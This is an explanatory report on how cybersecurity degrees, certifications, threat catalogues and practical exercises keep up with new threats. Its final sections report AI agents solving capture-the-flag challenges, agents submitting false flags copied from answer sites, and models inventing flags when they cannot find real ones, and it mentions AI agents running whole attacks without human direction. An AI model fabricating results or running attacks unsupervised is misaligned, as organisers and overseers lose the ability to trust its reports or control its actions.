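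Knapp and colleagues describe how two certifying bodies updated their certificates. In a workforce survey by ISC2, 70% of respondents thought a certificate in cloud security would be relevant. ISC2 launched one in 2015 and added cloud material to its CISSP certificate. ISACA, which certifies auditors of information systems, reorganised an exam after studying the tasks its certificate holders performed. Doctors' boards do something similar. ABIM recently revised its exam outlines for five specialties after more than 7,500 certified doctors commented on them.

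ISC2 has revised the CISSP about every three years since 2009. In April 2015 it reorganised ten subject areas, or "domains", into eight. In the version that took effect on 15 April 2024, security and risk management has the largest weight, at 16%. Asset security and software development security have 10% each, security assessment and testing has 12%, and the other four domains have 13% each. ISC2 changed only two weights from the May 2021 version, moving one percentage point from software development security to security and risk management. Most of the updates are to the topics listed within each domain.

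A new CISSP outline replaces the old one on the day it takes effect. CompTIA, which runs the entry-level Security+ exam, gives candidates more time. It launched a new version in November 2023 and retired the old one at the end of July 2024, so people who had nearly finished studying for the old exam could still take it.

CISSP holders don't have to sit new versions of the exam, so someone who passed in 2015 can still be certified without having answered a question from any later version. To keep the certificate, they pay an annual fee and earn 120 credits every three years, mostly at one credit per hour of training or other professional activity. ISC2 keeps its exam up to date, but for people who have already passed, it relies on counting hours, which has the same weakness here as in medicine.

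Surveys also have a built-in delay. Practitioners can report only the work they already do, so a new kind of attack gets little weight until many of them deal with it. The certifying body must then analyse the answers and write new questions, and the resulting outline may stay in use for three years.

### Building a course around exam outlines

Even with these delays, a certifying body can survey far more practitioners than a university department can. Knapp and colleagues therefore proposed that universities use certification outlines to keep their cybersecurity degrees current. Certifying bodies have a strong reason to keep their exams relevant, because they compete for candidates and will lose them if employers stop valuing the exam. Using these outlines would also leave lecturers more time to think about how to teach the material.

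The researchers tried this at a medium-sized private university in the eastern United States, on a degree that began in August 2015. The faculty designed nine courses to cover the whole CISSP outline, but ISC2 revised the outline before they had taught any of them. The revision required no major changes, but it prompted them to compare the degree with three more certificates from two other organisations.

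Lecturers who had passed each exam estimated how much of every course was relevant to it. The ethical hacking course, for example, was entirely relevant to the Certified Ethical Hacker exam, but only 35% relevant to the CISSP and 10% to a certificate for security managers. The lecturers then looked for a course that covered each exam topic. This second check is better for finding gaps, because a course can be full of relevant material and still leave out half the exam. As a result, the department renamed its advanced network security course "Ethical Hacking", focused it on the Certified Ethical Hacker exam and added more practical work.

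Knapp and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison every year and whenever an exam changes. Different bodies revise their exams in different years, so a department that follows several of them gets some new material each year. Knapp and colleagues also advise lecturers to become certified themselves, because they would then have to take continuing education, which includes training on new threats.

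The case study shows that the method is workable, but not that it produces better graduates. The lecturers assessed their own courses, and the coverage they reported, 100% of all four exams, is suspiciously high. The researchers didn't compare students' exam results or later performance with those of students on any other degree.

Knapp and colleagues also discuss a 2011 objection from Michael Locasto and others that certificates focus too much on outdated technology. They accept that a degree needs newer material as well, and report that the department added topics such as internet-connected devices without dropping any exam content. This answers the objection reasonably well.

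It is a weaker answer to the worry about teaching to a vendor's test. Knapp and colleagues suggest that a final-year course could be an intensive exam "boot camp", with an official study guide as its textbook. EC-Council, which runs the ethical hacking exam, also produces preparation slides and online labs for it. A department that adopted all of this would let an outside supplier choose its topics, exercises and assessment. Many of these exams also reward remembering facts and definitions, although Knapp and colleagues themselves insist that students need to reason through unfamiliar problems. It seems sensible for a department to check its courses for gaps against the exam outline, but using the exam to decide what students should be able to do gives the supplier too much control.

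### Accreditation and federal designation

Accreditors can make a whole computing department review its courses. ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees, expects departments to show continuous improvement and requires them to keep checking whether students are learning what the degree is meant to teach.

But accreditation can also make updating harder. Harris and Patten's *Using Bloom's and Webb's Taxonomies to Integrate Emerging Cybersecurity Topics* describes an information technology degree at the University of South Carolina in 2015. The degree had to cover 13 areas of knowledge, and the university capped the number of credits, so they could hardly add a course without dropping another. The model curriculum they used to meet ABET's guidelines dated from 2008. They moved basic security topics from a final-year course into earlier ones, which made room for newer topics without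 adding credits.

The US National Security Agency, working with the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, designates colleges and universities as National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity. To qualify, an institution must show, among other things, that its courses cover a set of required "knowledge units". The designation lasts five years, and then the institution has to apply again.

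Colleges can teach cybersecurity without the designation, but it attracts students and makes them eligible for some federal money. The Department of Defense, for example, runs a cybersecurity scholarship open only to students at designated institutions. If the agencies add a topic to the requirements, hundreds of colleges have a financial reason to teach it by the time they next apply. But a college that has just renewed its designation may have several years before anyone checks.

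Reviewers can tell from documents whether a course includes a topic, but judging how well students have learned it is much harder. Knapp and colleagues add that the scheme is centred on the United States, and that a department which teaches only the required minimum will have little to set it apart from others.

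## How new threats get into cybersecurity courses

Researchers report new software flaws every day, but an American college can go five years between checks on its cybersecurity designation. In the meantime, lecturers update their courses from published lists of flaws, attack methods and skills. Some lists change daily and others only once or twice a decade, so a lecturer can plan a course around the slower lists and take examples from the faster ones. This works fairly well for individual attacks, but the bigger problem is that many courses leave out subjects that curriculum guidelines have recommended for years.

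### One flaw, from discovery to the classroom

A good example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to log events. The flaw became public in December 2021. An attacker could type specially prepared text into a login box. When the program recorded the text, Log4j treated part of it as an instruction, fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) describes what follows such a disclosure as a race lasting hours, days or weeks, in which attackers look for computers without the fix while the people who run those computers try to install it.

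The first formal step is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a numbered public record of one flaw in particular products. Log4Shell's record appeared on 10 December. The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that attackers have used. A lecturer could therefore have had a new example, with evidence that it mattered, almost immediately.

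The nonprofit MITRE released the next version of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, on 25 April 2022, four and a half months later. The OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, did not change until November 2025, almost four years later. Neither delay mattered much for teaching, because ATT&CK already had an entry for attackers who exploit a program that is open to the internet, and the 2021 Top 10 already had categories for injection attacks and outdated components.

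Most of the delay in the classroom comes from the timetable. A lecturer who taught injection attacks in October 2021 might not have taught them again until October 2022. Updating the session would have required only a new example and perhaps a new exercise. Its aim, to explain how a program can treat data as instructions, would have stayed the same, so the department would not have had to approve a new course description.

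### Too many flaws to analyse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, lists CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. It once aimed to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every record. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but couldn't clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. The NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

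Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to a smaller group of records. ITPro reports that these are the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day, and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. NIST labels the rest "lowest priority" and no longer schedules them for immediate analysis, so a student who finds no NIST analysis of a flaw can't conclude that it is harmless. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and it lets users request an analysis by email. CISA's catalogue is probably the better place to look for teaching examples.

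No course could cover flaws one by one. MITRE also keeps a dictionary of weaknesses, which are the types of mistake that cause flaws, and ranks the 25 most dangerous. The 2025 ranking used 39,080 CVE records from the year to June 2025, or about 107 a day (MITRE, 2025). MITRE collected the final data that November, when the oldest records were 17 months old. That is slow for someone defending a network but fine for a lecturer, because programmers keep making the same types of mistake long after fixing any particular flaw.

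### Attack methods, twice a year

ATT&CK covers what attackers do rather than software flaws. MITRE divides it into tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, one tactic is stealing passwords, and one technique for that is copying them from a computer's memory. Each technique has a number, so lecturers, employers and software makers can be sure they mean the same thing.

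MITRE's *Version History* lists a new version every April and October since late 2020. A technique that is ready to be added at a random point in the year will therefore take about three months on average to appear, and six at most. Someone must first notice the technique and report it, which adds to the delay. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks. MITRE thanks 12 contributors, several of them from security companies. It also has an outside advisory council, but MITRE makes the final decisions.

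Each release lists its changes in one format for people and another for software. A department that labelled its sessions with technique numbers could use a short program to find the sessions that need attention. Most changes add or correct entries, but some affect the structure. Version 19, described in the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Anyone with a session on the old tactic had to sort its techniques under the new headings, although the attacks had not changed. Releases can also restore old entries, as version 20 did with a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, four years earlier.

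Frameworks like ATT&CK can lag behind attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted existing ATT&CK categories. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they used AI agents that ran whole attacks and chose each next step without human direction, but ATT&CK had no ID number for this. Anthropic was discussing the gap with MITRE in June 2026, and MITRE added some AI-focused techniques in ATT&CK version 20 four months later. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) is also expanding ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

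ATT&CK's defenders can reasonably reply, based on the same study, that a student who knew the existing techniques would have recognised each step in these attacks. But the student would have been less prepared for how quickly an AI agent could link the steps, so a lecturer can't rely on the catalogue alone to teach that.

### The OWASP Top 10, every few years

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published its latest list of web application security risks in November 2025, the first update in four years. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains which risks moved on the list and why.

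| Place in 2025 | Category | Place in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | 1 |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | 5 |
| 3 | Software supply chain failures | 6, as "Vulnerable and outdated components" |
| 4 | Cryptographic failures | 2 |
| 5 | Injection | 3 |
| 6 | Insecure design | 4 |
| 7 | Authentication failures | 7 |
| 8 | Software or data integrity failures | 8 |
| 9 | Security logging and alerting failures | 9 |
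| 10 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions | New |

The tenth category from 2021, server-side request forgery, is now part of broken access control. In this attack, someone tricks a server into requesting data from internal systems that outsiders can't reach. All ten of the 2021 categories therefore remain in some form, and a lecturer who had built a course on them would need to add one topic, broaden another and reorder the rest. The 2021 update was more disruptive. SecurityWeek reports that it drew on almost 400 types of weakness instead of 30, and it introduced three new categories.

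OWASP fills eight of the ten places from test data, which in 2025 covered more than 2.8 million applications. It counts how many applications have at least one example of a weakness, so an application with 4,000 examples counts the same as one with four. The ranking also depends on how easily attackers can exploit each weakness and how much damage that can do, which is probably why cryptographic failures rank below broken access control even though they affected slightly more applications (3.80% compared with 3.73%).

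The other two places come from a survey of practitioners, because test data always lag behind new threats. Someone has to discover a weakness, work out how to test for it and build the test into automated tools, which OWASP says takes weeks to years. Supply chain failures, in which attackers compromise a component or tool that other software depends on, had the fewest occurrences in the 2025 data. Yet they were the most common concern among the more than 220 professionals surveyed (Hipolito, 2025, *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern*). Survey answers are less objective than test results, but without them the list would leave out risks that nobody can yet test for at scale.

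A short, well-known list can also encourage box-ticking. Black Kite's *The OWASP Top 10 2021 Highlights Changes in Cybersecurity* notes that most companies treat the Top 10 as a standard, although OWASP calls it an "awareness document". A lecturer could make the same mistake by giving one lecture per category and assuming that students then understand web security. Each OWASP category covers up to 40 types of weakness, partly so that trainers can choose the ones that matter for the programming language they teach. Like an exam outline, the list is more useful for finding gaps in a course than for setting its aims.

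### Skills frameworks and bodies of knowledge

Degree planners need a more stable and much broader guide than a list of attacks. In 2017, four computing associations jointly published curriculum guidelines for cybersecurity degrees. The guidelines divide the subject into eight areas: the security of data, software, components, connections and systems, and the human, organisational and societal sides of security. ABET, the accreditor, requires the same eight. *A Model Curriculum for Programs of Study in Information Security/Cybersecurity* (Whitman and Mattord, 2021) points out that ABET specifies topics but not courses, so a department can decide where to teach each topic and which examples to use.

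The UK government sponsors the Cybersecurity Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), which has a chapter on each area of the field. The 2019 edition had 19 areas in five groups. In March 2021, CyBOK added two more areas, applied cryptography and mathematical methods for proving that software is secure.

The US National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE, unrelated to the British health body) bases its framework on jobs, listing the tasks in each role and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. The 2017 version had seven categories of work and 31 specialties. In 2020 NICE dropped these divisions and moved the details out of the main document into separate resources, so it could update them without reissuing the whole framework.

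These documents divide up the field differently, and even differ on what belongs in it. Van Oorschot (2021), in *Co-evolution of Security’s Body of Knowledge and Curricula*, compares them with several others and argues that there is no single correct view, because each was written for a different purpose. An employer filling a job and a professor planning a degree can reasonably want different lists.

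The disagreement still makes it hard to measure whether a course is complete. van Oorschot describes a study that used CyBOK's five groups to judge how broad four other frameworks were. The 2017 guidelines were the most balanced, NICE was less balanced, and a British professional institute's framework included little on two of the groups. But a framework could score well simply because it reflects the same view of the field as CyBOK. In another study, researchers used the eight areas of the 2017 guidelines to examine European degrees and had to borrow a ninth, on operating and maintaining systems, from NICE. It seems sensible for a department to plan with one framework and use a second to look for gaps.

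### Keeping the structure and changing the examples

For example, Yates, Frydenberg and colleagues used the 2017 guidelines to plan an undergraduate course at Bentley University in Massachusetts, which they describe in *Dotting i's and Crossing T's* (2019). Students worked through eleven textbook chapters, then moved on to five other readings in week 12. Each student also did a project on a current topic, worth 45% of the grade. In spring 2018 the topics were malware on mobile phones, threats from a bank's own staff, and business uses of blockchain (the technology behind Bitcoin).

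The textbook chapters could stay in place for years while the readings and projects changed. Some of the extra readings were not recent, including the original Bitcoin paper from 2008 and another paper from 2010, so most of the new material came from the projects. The course had only three students, whom Yates and colleagues describe as conscientious. Supervising 60 such projects would take much more work, although they suggest that larger classes could work in teams.

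Some experts support building courses around lasting ideas. Van Oorschot describes two studies, begun in 2014, in which 36 security specialists ranked topics for a first course and for new employees. They ranked privacy and ethics at the top and the use of modern tools near the bottom, and generally preferred concepts to particular technologies. Most were academics, so employers might have ranked the topics differently.

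Whitman and Mattord recommend teaching security throughout a computing degree as well as in separate courses. A database course can cover privacy, for example, and a networking course can cover firewalls. This helps students see security as part of ordinary work. It also means more lecturers have to keep their security material current, and some of them may not follow the field closely.

### Adding AI to the standards

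Sometimes a new subject doesn't fit into the existing structure. By the early 2020s, attackers and defenders were both using AI, and AI systems had become targets themselves. The National Security Agency's scheme for designating colleges had no knowledge units that combined AI with cybersecurity, so the agency and the US National Science Foundation backed two new programmes of study. *CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, describes both programmes. SecureAI teaches students to protect AI systems, and AICyber teaches them to use AI in cybersecurity.

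Twelve experts from nine designated colleges wrote the knowledge units. They produced six "Straw Man" drafts and collected comments at workshops and online meetings, then published a "Stone Man" version with input from more than 200 people. They used AI assistants to help word the descriptions and learning outcomes. The process took less than five months.

Both programmes start with the same foundations, including basic programming, mathematics, machine learning, and AI law and ethics. SecureAI then requires subjects such as deep learning and adversarial learning, which deals with attempts to fool or corrupt a model. AICyber requires networking, network defence and the use of AI to assess security. Colleges can add optional units, such as one on using AI to attack systems.

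Sixteen colleges tested the approval process between March and June 2025, four for SecureAI and twelve for AICyber. Each had to hold one of the agency's cybersecurity designations already. The colleges submitted course outlines with lab exercises, samples of students' work, and a table showing where they taught each unit. They also had to link what students learned to job roles in the NICE framework or its Defense Department equivalent. Kaza and colleagues expected the first programmes to be recognised by October 2025, so the process would take roughly a year from first draft to recognition.

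That is fast for an academic standard, and faster than ISC2's three-year cycle for revising the CISSP. But researchers had already been publishing attacks on machine learning for more than a decade, so most of the delay came before anyone started writing the standard. The pilot tested whether colleges could meet the requirements, but Kaza and colleagues don't report whether graduates became better at securing AI.

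They acknowledge that AI tools will keep changing, that few lecturers know both AI and security, and that smaller colleges may struggle to pay for labs. They also warn that colleges must go beyond "checkbox compliance" when teaching ethics and law.

### Asking practitioners directly

Departments can add a topic before it appears in a national standard. Many have a curriculum committee or advisory board that includes people from industry, who can point out a missing topic as soon as it matters in their work. Ngac (2021) argues in *Direct From the Practitioner* that these groups tend to be small because members have different schedules and priorities, and that their small size limits the range of ideas.

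Ngac instead used a survey while developing a graduate course in cybersecurity management. Ngac sent a list of topics to about 50 LinkedIn contacts and asked them to choose the important ones, suggest others and pass the survey on. After two weeks, Ngac had 18 usable replies from practitioners, 14 from the original contacts and four from people they knew. Ngac gave high priority to topics with at least 15 votes and folded those with ten or fewer into larger topics. Security during downsizing, for example, became part of the session on mergers.

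The respondents also suggested 73 more topics, which took Ngac about three hours to sort. Many were subtopics of those already on the list. The only new topic to come out of them was contracts, law and regulation, which 13 of the 18 respondents had suggested in some form. Several respondents also offered to teach or give guest lectures. Practitioners who teach can discuss a recent attack before the reading list is updated.

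The survey took few resources and produced a clear improvement. Respondents endorsed most of Ngac's original list, but this is weak evidence that the list was right, because they came from one person's professional network and saw the proposed topics before suggesting their own. Some of their suggestions also reflected narrow specialties. A department could get a more independent check by asking strangers an open question first and showing them the list afterwards.

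### Do courses keep up?

Universities have been slow to follow even the stable guidelines. In *Cybersecurity Study Programs*, Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2025) examined 133 programmes at 101 universities, most of them highly ranked, in 24 countries. Only 45 programmes had "cyber" in their name. Of those, 25 taught organisational security (such as risk management), 12 taught societal topics (such as cybercrime and law), and six taught human security (which includes how attackers manipulate people). Five programmes covered all three areas.

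The guidelines had recommended this material for seven years, so rapid changes in attacks can't explain why it was missing. Vykopal and colleagues think that master's programmes, which usually last a year or two, run out of time and put technical subjects first. If they are right, better lists of threats won't help much, because departments already know what they are leaving out.

The figures may exaggerate the gap. The researchers relied on websites, which can be out of date, and generally ignored a subject if it took up only one or two topics in a longer course. The earlier study of more than 100 European master's programmes found that societal security was among the better-covered areas. The later study's sample also missed many American colleges that follow official requirements closely. The National Security Agency had designated 444 institutions by July 2024, but had validated only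 six of the 17 American cyber programmes in the sample. A famous university probably needs the designation less to attract students.

Courses can also be compared with job adverts. Vykopal and colleagues cite an analysis of 17,929 cybersecurity adverts in which employers strongly emphasised communication, teamwork and problem-solving, alongside technical skills such as protecting data. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) combines 12,161 adverts with 49,002 posts from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask one another for help. The posts are useful because adverts list what employers think they want, while questions from people at work may show what those people find difficult.

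Employers' most consistent complaint is that graduates can't apply what they know. A 2024 review of programmes at 100 designated American institutions, which Vykopal and colleagues also cite, found that curriculum guidelines emphasised understanding concepts, while employers expected graduates to use those concepts. Of the 45 cyber programmes, 27 required a final project or thesis, five required an internship, and six required neither.

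## Practical cybersecurity exercises and the work of keeping them current

Employers complain that cybersecurity graduates can't apply what they know, and the usual remedy is more practice. In a practical exercise, students attack or defend a system that nobody depends on, see what works and change their approach. Keeping the exercise software running takes a lot of work, but the bigger problem since early 2026 is that AI agents can solve many of the tasks.

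### Labs, contests and simulated networks

A packaged lab consists of software with a known weakness, instructions and questions to answer. The best-known collection is SEED Labs, which Wenliang Du of Syracuse University has developed since 2002 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. According to Du's Udemy profile, the collection has more than 40 labs and is used at over 1,100 institutions in 80 countries. Students run the labs in a container or a virtual machine, which works like a separate computer inside their own, so everyone starts with the same old software and a mistake can't damage anything else. An instructor's guide, linhbngo's *Introduction to SEED Labs*, recommends containers because they are lightweight, although they can be awkward on Windows. Virtual machines isolate the lab fully but need huge files.

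The labs are open source, so a lecturer can change a task without rebuilding the underlying software. The University at Buffalo, for example, uses its own versions of some instructions and assignments.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, organisers hide a short string of text, the "flag", behind a planted weakness. Students who exploit the weakness find the flag and submit it for points. Marking is automatic, so the format is cheap to run for thousands of people. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Jeopardy" contests, in which teams solve separate challenges, from attack-defence contests, in which they attack one another's systems while protecting their own.

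Whole courses can be built around such challenges. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at Arizona State University with 396 challenges, which together make up 80% of the grade. The instructions become less detailed as the challenges get harder. In 2019, picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for school and university students, arranged its 122 challenges so that the two most advanced each took nine steps to reach. Organisers usually write new challenges for each contest and can keep the old ones for practice.

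Exercises on simulated networks, often called cyber ranges, most closely resemble the job. A team runs a small organisation's computers while other people attack them. Organisers can choose those attacks from ATT&CK and change them each year. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes two-day events in which teams have incomplete information and no step-by-step instructions, and often receive only a score as feedback. The researchers therefore gave each team a timeline of its score, with the important events marked, as soon as the exercise ended.

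In a tabletop exercise, participants practice the decisions they would make during a cyber incident, but without a network to work on. Masaryk University in the Czech Republic ends a 13-week course with one, according to *From Paper to Platform* (2024). In similar exercises described in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026), teams worked through up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious address or emailing the people affected. Tabletop exercises are probably the easiest format to update, since adding a new incident means writing new messages but doesn't require new machines.

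### Why old attacks stay in the course

The last module of the Arizona State course teaches memory corruption, a type of error that attackers have exploited for decades. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 16-character name but never checks the length. If someone types 40 characters, the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the address of the program's next instruction, which would let the person typing influence what the program does.

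Modern computers block the simplest versions of this attack, so a lab may have to switch those defences off. The exercise is still worthwhile because students can watch each step happen, which they can't do with a break-in at a company. They also learn the general rule that a program must not let a stranger's input become instructions. Log4Shell in 2021 and an April 2025 attack on Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, both depended on programs breaking this rule. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), an automated job ran an outsider's text as a command.

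Students may not see the connection between an old attack and a recent one by themselves. Research on problem-based learning in medicine found no general problem-solving skill, and a student who is good at finding memory errors could easily miss the same underlying mistake in a web application. It seems safer to teach the two attacks together.

### A principle from 1975

Some of the field's principles, like some of its attacks, are decades old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or a stolen password and leaves investigators fewer programs to check afterwards. In a 2017 university lecture, *CSE 127*, Levchenko showed students the original page.

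The eight principles have not lasted equally well. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, but simplicity and complete mediation (checking every attempt at access) had not.

### Turning an incident into a case study

A second attack on Grafana Labs, in May 2026, is a good case for teaching least privilege. It began at TanStack, a project that publishes free software components. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Grafana's automated systems ran the malicious code, which leaked credentials (digital keys that let programs into other systems).

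To build a case study, a teacher first needs a detailed public post-mortem, the organisation's own account of what went wrong. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), for example, includes a timeline precise to the minute. The teacher then picks out the moments when staff had to make a decision and writes a question about each.

| Time in May 2026 (UTC) | What happened | Question for the class |
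|---|---|---|
| 11th, 19:21 | Malicious code leaked credentials. Staff replaced those they believed were exposed, but missed one. | Should they replace only those, or everything the code might have reached? |
| 14th, 07:21 | An attacker used the missed credential to change some code, and began copying repositories (stores of code and documents) six hours later. | What alert could have caught this? |
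| 16th, 08:30 | The security team learned of a ransom demand from the previous evening. | Should they cut off automated access now, or confirm the theft first? |
| 16th, 17:39 | Staff confirmed the break-in. | Should the company pay? |
| 18th, 03:08 | Staff began a freeze on all non-critical code changes. | What must they check before work resumes? |

In class, the teacher reveals one row at a time and asks students to decide before revealing the next. Otherwise hindsight makes the first question too easy, because students who know about the missed credential will say that staff should have replaced everything. The staff thought they had done enough. Grafana Labs (2026) explained in an earlier update that staff had wrongly judged one automated process to be unaffected.

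The timeline also gives students figures for weighing the choice. Staff had 60 hours between the leak and the attacker's first change to the code. They later replaced or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached, which took about 28 hours. A class can debate whether that much disruption would have been reasonable on 11 May, when nobody knew of a theft. Grafana refused to pay the ransom, citing the FBI's position that payment guarantees nothing and encourages more crime.

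Students can then discuss least privilege. One stolen credential was enough to copy all the company's repositories. Afterwards, Grafana moved to credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what a particular job needs. But it had already reported introducing short-lived credentials after the 2025 attack, and had listed restricting their privileges among its "ongoing efforts". Grafana's engineers knew the principle, so students have to explain why applying it took so long. The amount of work is one plausible reason, since the company later had to audit 280 applications and scan 1,200 repositories.

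A post-mortem is also a company's account of its own incident. Grafana hired an outside firm, Mandiant, which found no evidence of tampering with code delivered to users. Even so, the review's summary dates the suspension of all GitHub applications to 17 May, while its timeline lists it as complete on 16 May. Students who build their own timeline will notice such discrepancies.

One vivid case can also mislead students about what is typical. Filippo sorts many such attacks by root cause in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, which a teacher could use to show where Grafana's fits. The technical details will go out of date. GitHub, which hosts the repositories, added new controls over automated jobs in June 2026 and described them in terms of least privilege.

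### Do students learn from the exercises?

There is little good evidence that practical cybersecurity exercises help students learn. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites a review finding that research on cybersecurity education concentrates on content and tools and rarely tests teaching methods rigorously.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes one of the stronger studies, a randomised trial by Glas and colleagues. The researchers redesigned an exercise that a company already used to train security analysts, giving it more structured feedback and guidance. They then assigned 144 students from two universities to the old or the new version. Students who used the new version finished sooner and liked it better, but the two groups learned the same amount. The trial is good evidence for the redesign,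 but it can't show how much either version taught, because no group went without the exercise. It also tested students rather than working analysts.

*EduSOC* (2026) tested students before and after they worked in a simulated security operations centre, the office where analysts watch for attacks. The average score of the 50 students rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.31 to 1.45). Most of the improvement came from the 19 postgraduate security students, who gained 1.95 points on average, while the 11 management students gained 0.09. The study had no comparison group, but its results suggest that a simulation mainly helps students who already know enough to follow it.

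Samples are also often unrepresentative. *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024) evaluated a simulated network with 31 selected students and instructors from one Spanish university. Of these, 71% were researchers and 90% rated their own computing skills at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their opinions are weak evidence of how beginners would cope.

Tompkins and colleagues had far more data, following 309 Arizona State students through a semester with an AI tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that answered questions with guiding questions. The students sent it 142,526 messages, and only 3.5% asked directly for a solution. In some conversations students asked specific questions, while in others they mostly pasted in code and error messages. Completion rates were similar for both styles in the introductory material, but in the most advanced material they were 14.3% higher for specific questions.

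Stronger students may ask better questions because they already understand more, so this study doesn't show that training students to ask better questions would help them. It also measured whether students finished the challenges, not what they could do later without the tutor. Tompkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on unassisted exams than students with no access.

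### Broken software and leaked answers

A lab on an old flaw needs a version of the software that still has it. If an update fixes the flaw, or the software disappears from the website that hosted it, the exercise stops working. Packing everything into a virtual machine postpones the problem, but someone still has to make sure the machine runs on students' newer laptops.

Cybersecurity contests can fail publicly. For a 2026 contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology, sylvie (2026) led the design of challenges. The contest website had problems for the first ten minutes, and the tool that gave teams their own copies of challenges had been written only a week earlier and was full of bugs.

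Much of this work falls on very few people. Du maintained SEED Labs for more than 20 years with help from students. According to the project's page, it has now outgrown individual effort, and the project is asking other teachers to contribute.

Irvine notes in *SEED Lab Extension and Parameterization* that lecturers also find it hard to reuse the labs without students reusing the previous year's answers. A lecturer can give each student slightly different values so that copied answers fail, but students can still copy the method unless the lecturer designs a new task.

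### What AI did to the contests

AI agents are a harder problem than leaked answers because they can solve challenges nobody has seen before. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude model in picoCTF, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. A year later, the contest no longer separated the best teams.

Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analysed six years of picoCTF data. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge was five minutes in 2026, compared with 40 to 340 minutes in the previous five years. The share of the field solving hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%, and the top 50 teams finished with identical scores.

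AI is by far the most likely explanation, but the platform doesn't record whether people use it, so Kearns and colleagues had to infer the cause. They argue that the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked answers usually produce a late cluster of solutions among weaker teams, but these solutions came from the strongest teams as soon as the contest opened.

The evidence that students are learning less is weaker. Among people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But percentile rank depends on how everyone else performs, so a student who learned a great deal without AI could still fall behind newcomers who used it.

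Some participants plainly didn't check what their agents were doing. Several complained to the organisers after their agents submitted false flags copied from websites that claimed to list the answers.

### How organisers and teachers have responded

Some organisers restricted the use of AI. At the Rochester contest, students could ask a chatbot to explain a concept but could not give it the challenge files. According to sylvie, the organisers looked for suspiciously fast solutions and for invented flags, which a model may produce when it can't find the real one. They also asked teams to explain their work. They disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams and reversed only one decision on appeal. Eight of the 36 highly ranked teams that took part avoided disqualification.

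The organisers checked mainly the top of the scoreboard, so they probably missed many others. Invented flags also expose only the models that fail, and sylvie doubted that the methods would still work six months later. *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* reports that organisers of another contest had to remove 65 teams before they had a clean top ten. A ban is easier to enforce in person. The Swiss university EPFL enforced one at an in-person final with 80 participants, but few contests could bring thousands of entrants together.

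Other organisers allow AI and mark how students use it. Xi and colleagues run a contest in which teams must submit their conversations with the AI or a full record of what their agent did. If the record doesn't explain how the team reached a correct flag, the team gets nothing for that challenge. In 2024, solving challenges counted for 50% of the marks and creativity for 30%. In 2025 the organisers swapped those weights, leaving 20% for the presentation. This marking scheme rewards students who can direct an agent well, which is a useful skill, but a good record doesn't prove that they could find the weakness themselves or notice when the agent was wrong.

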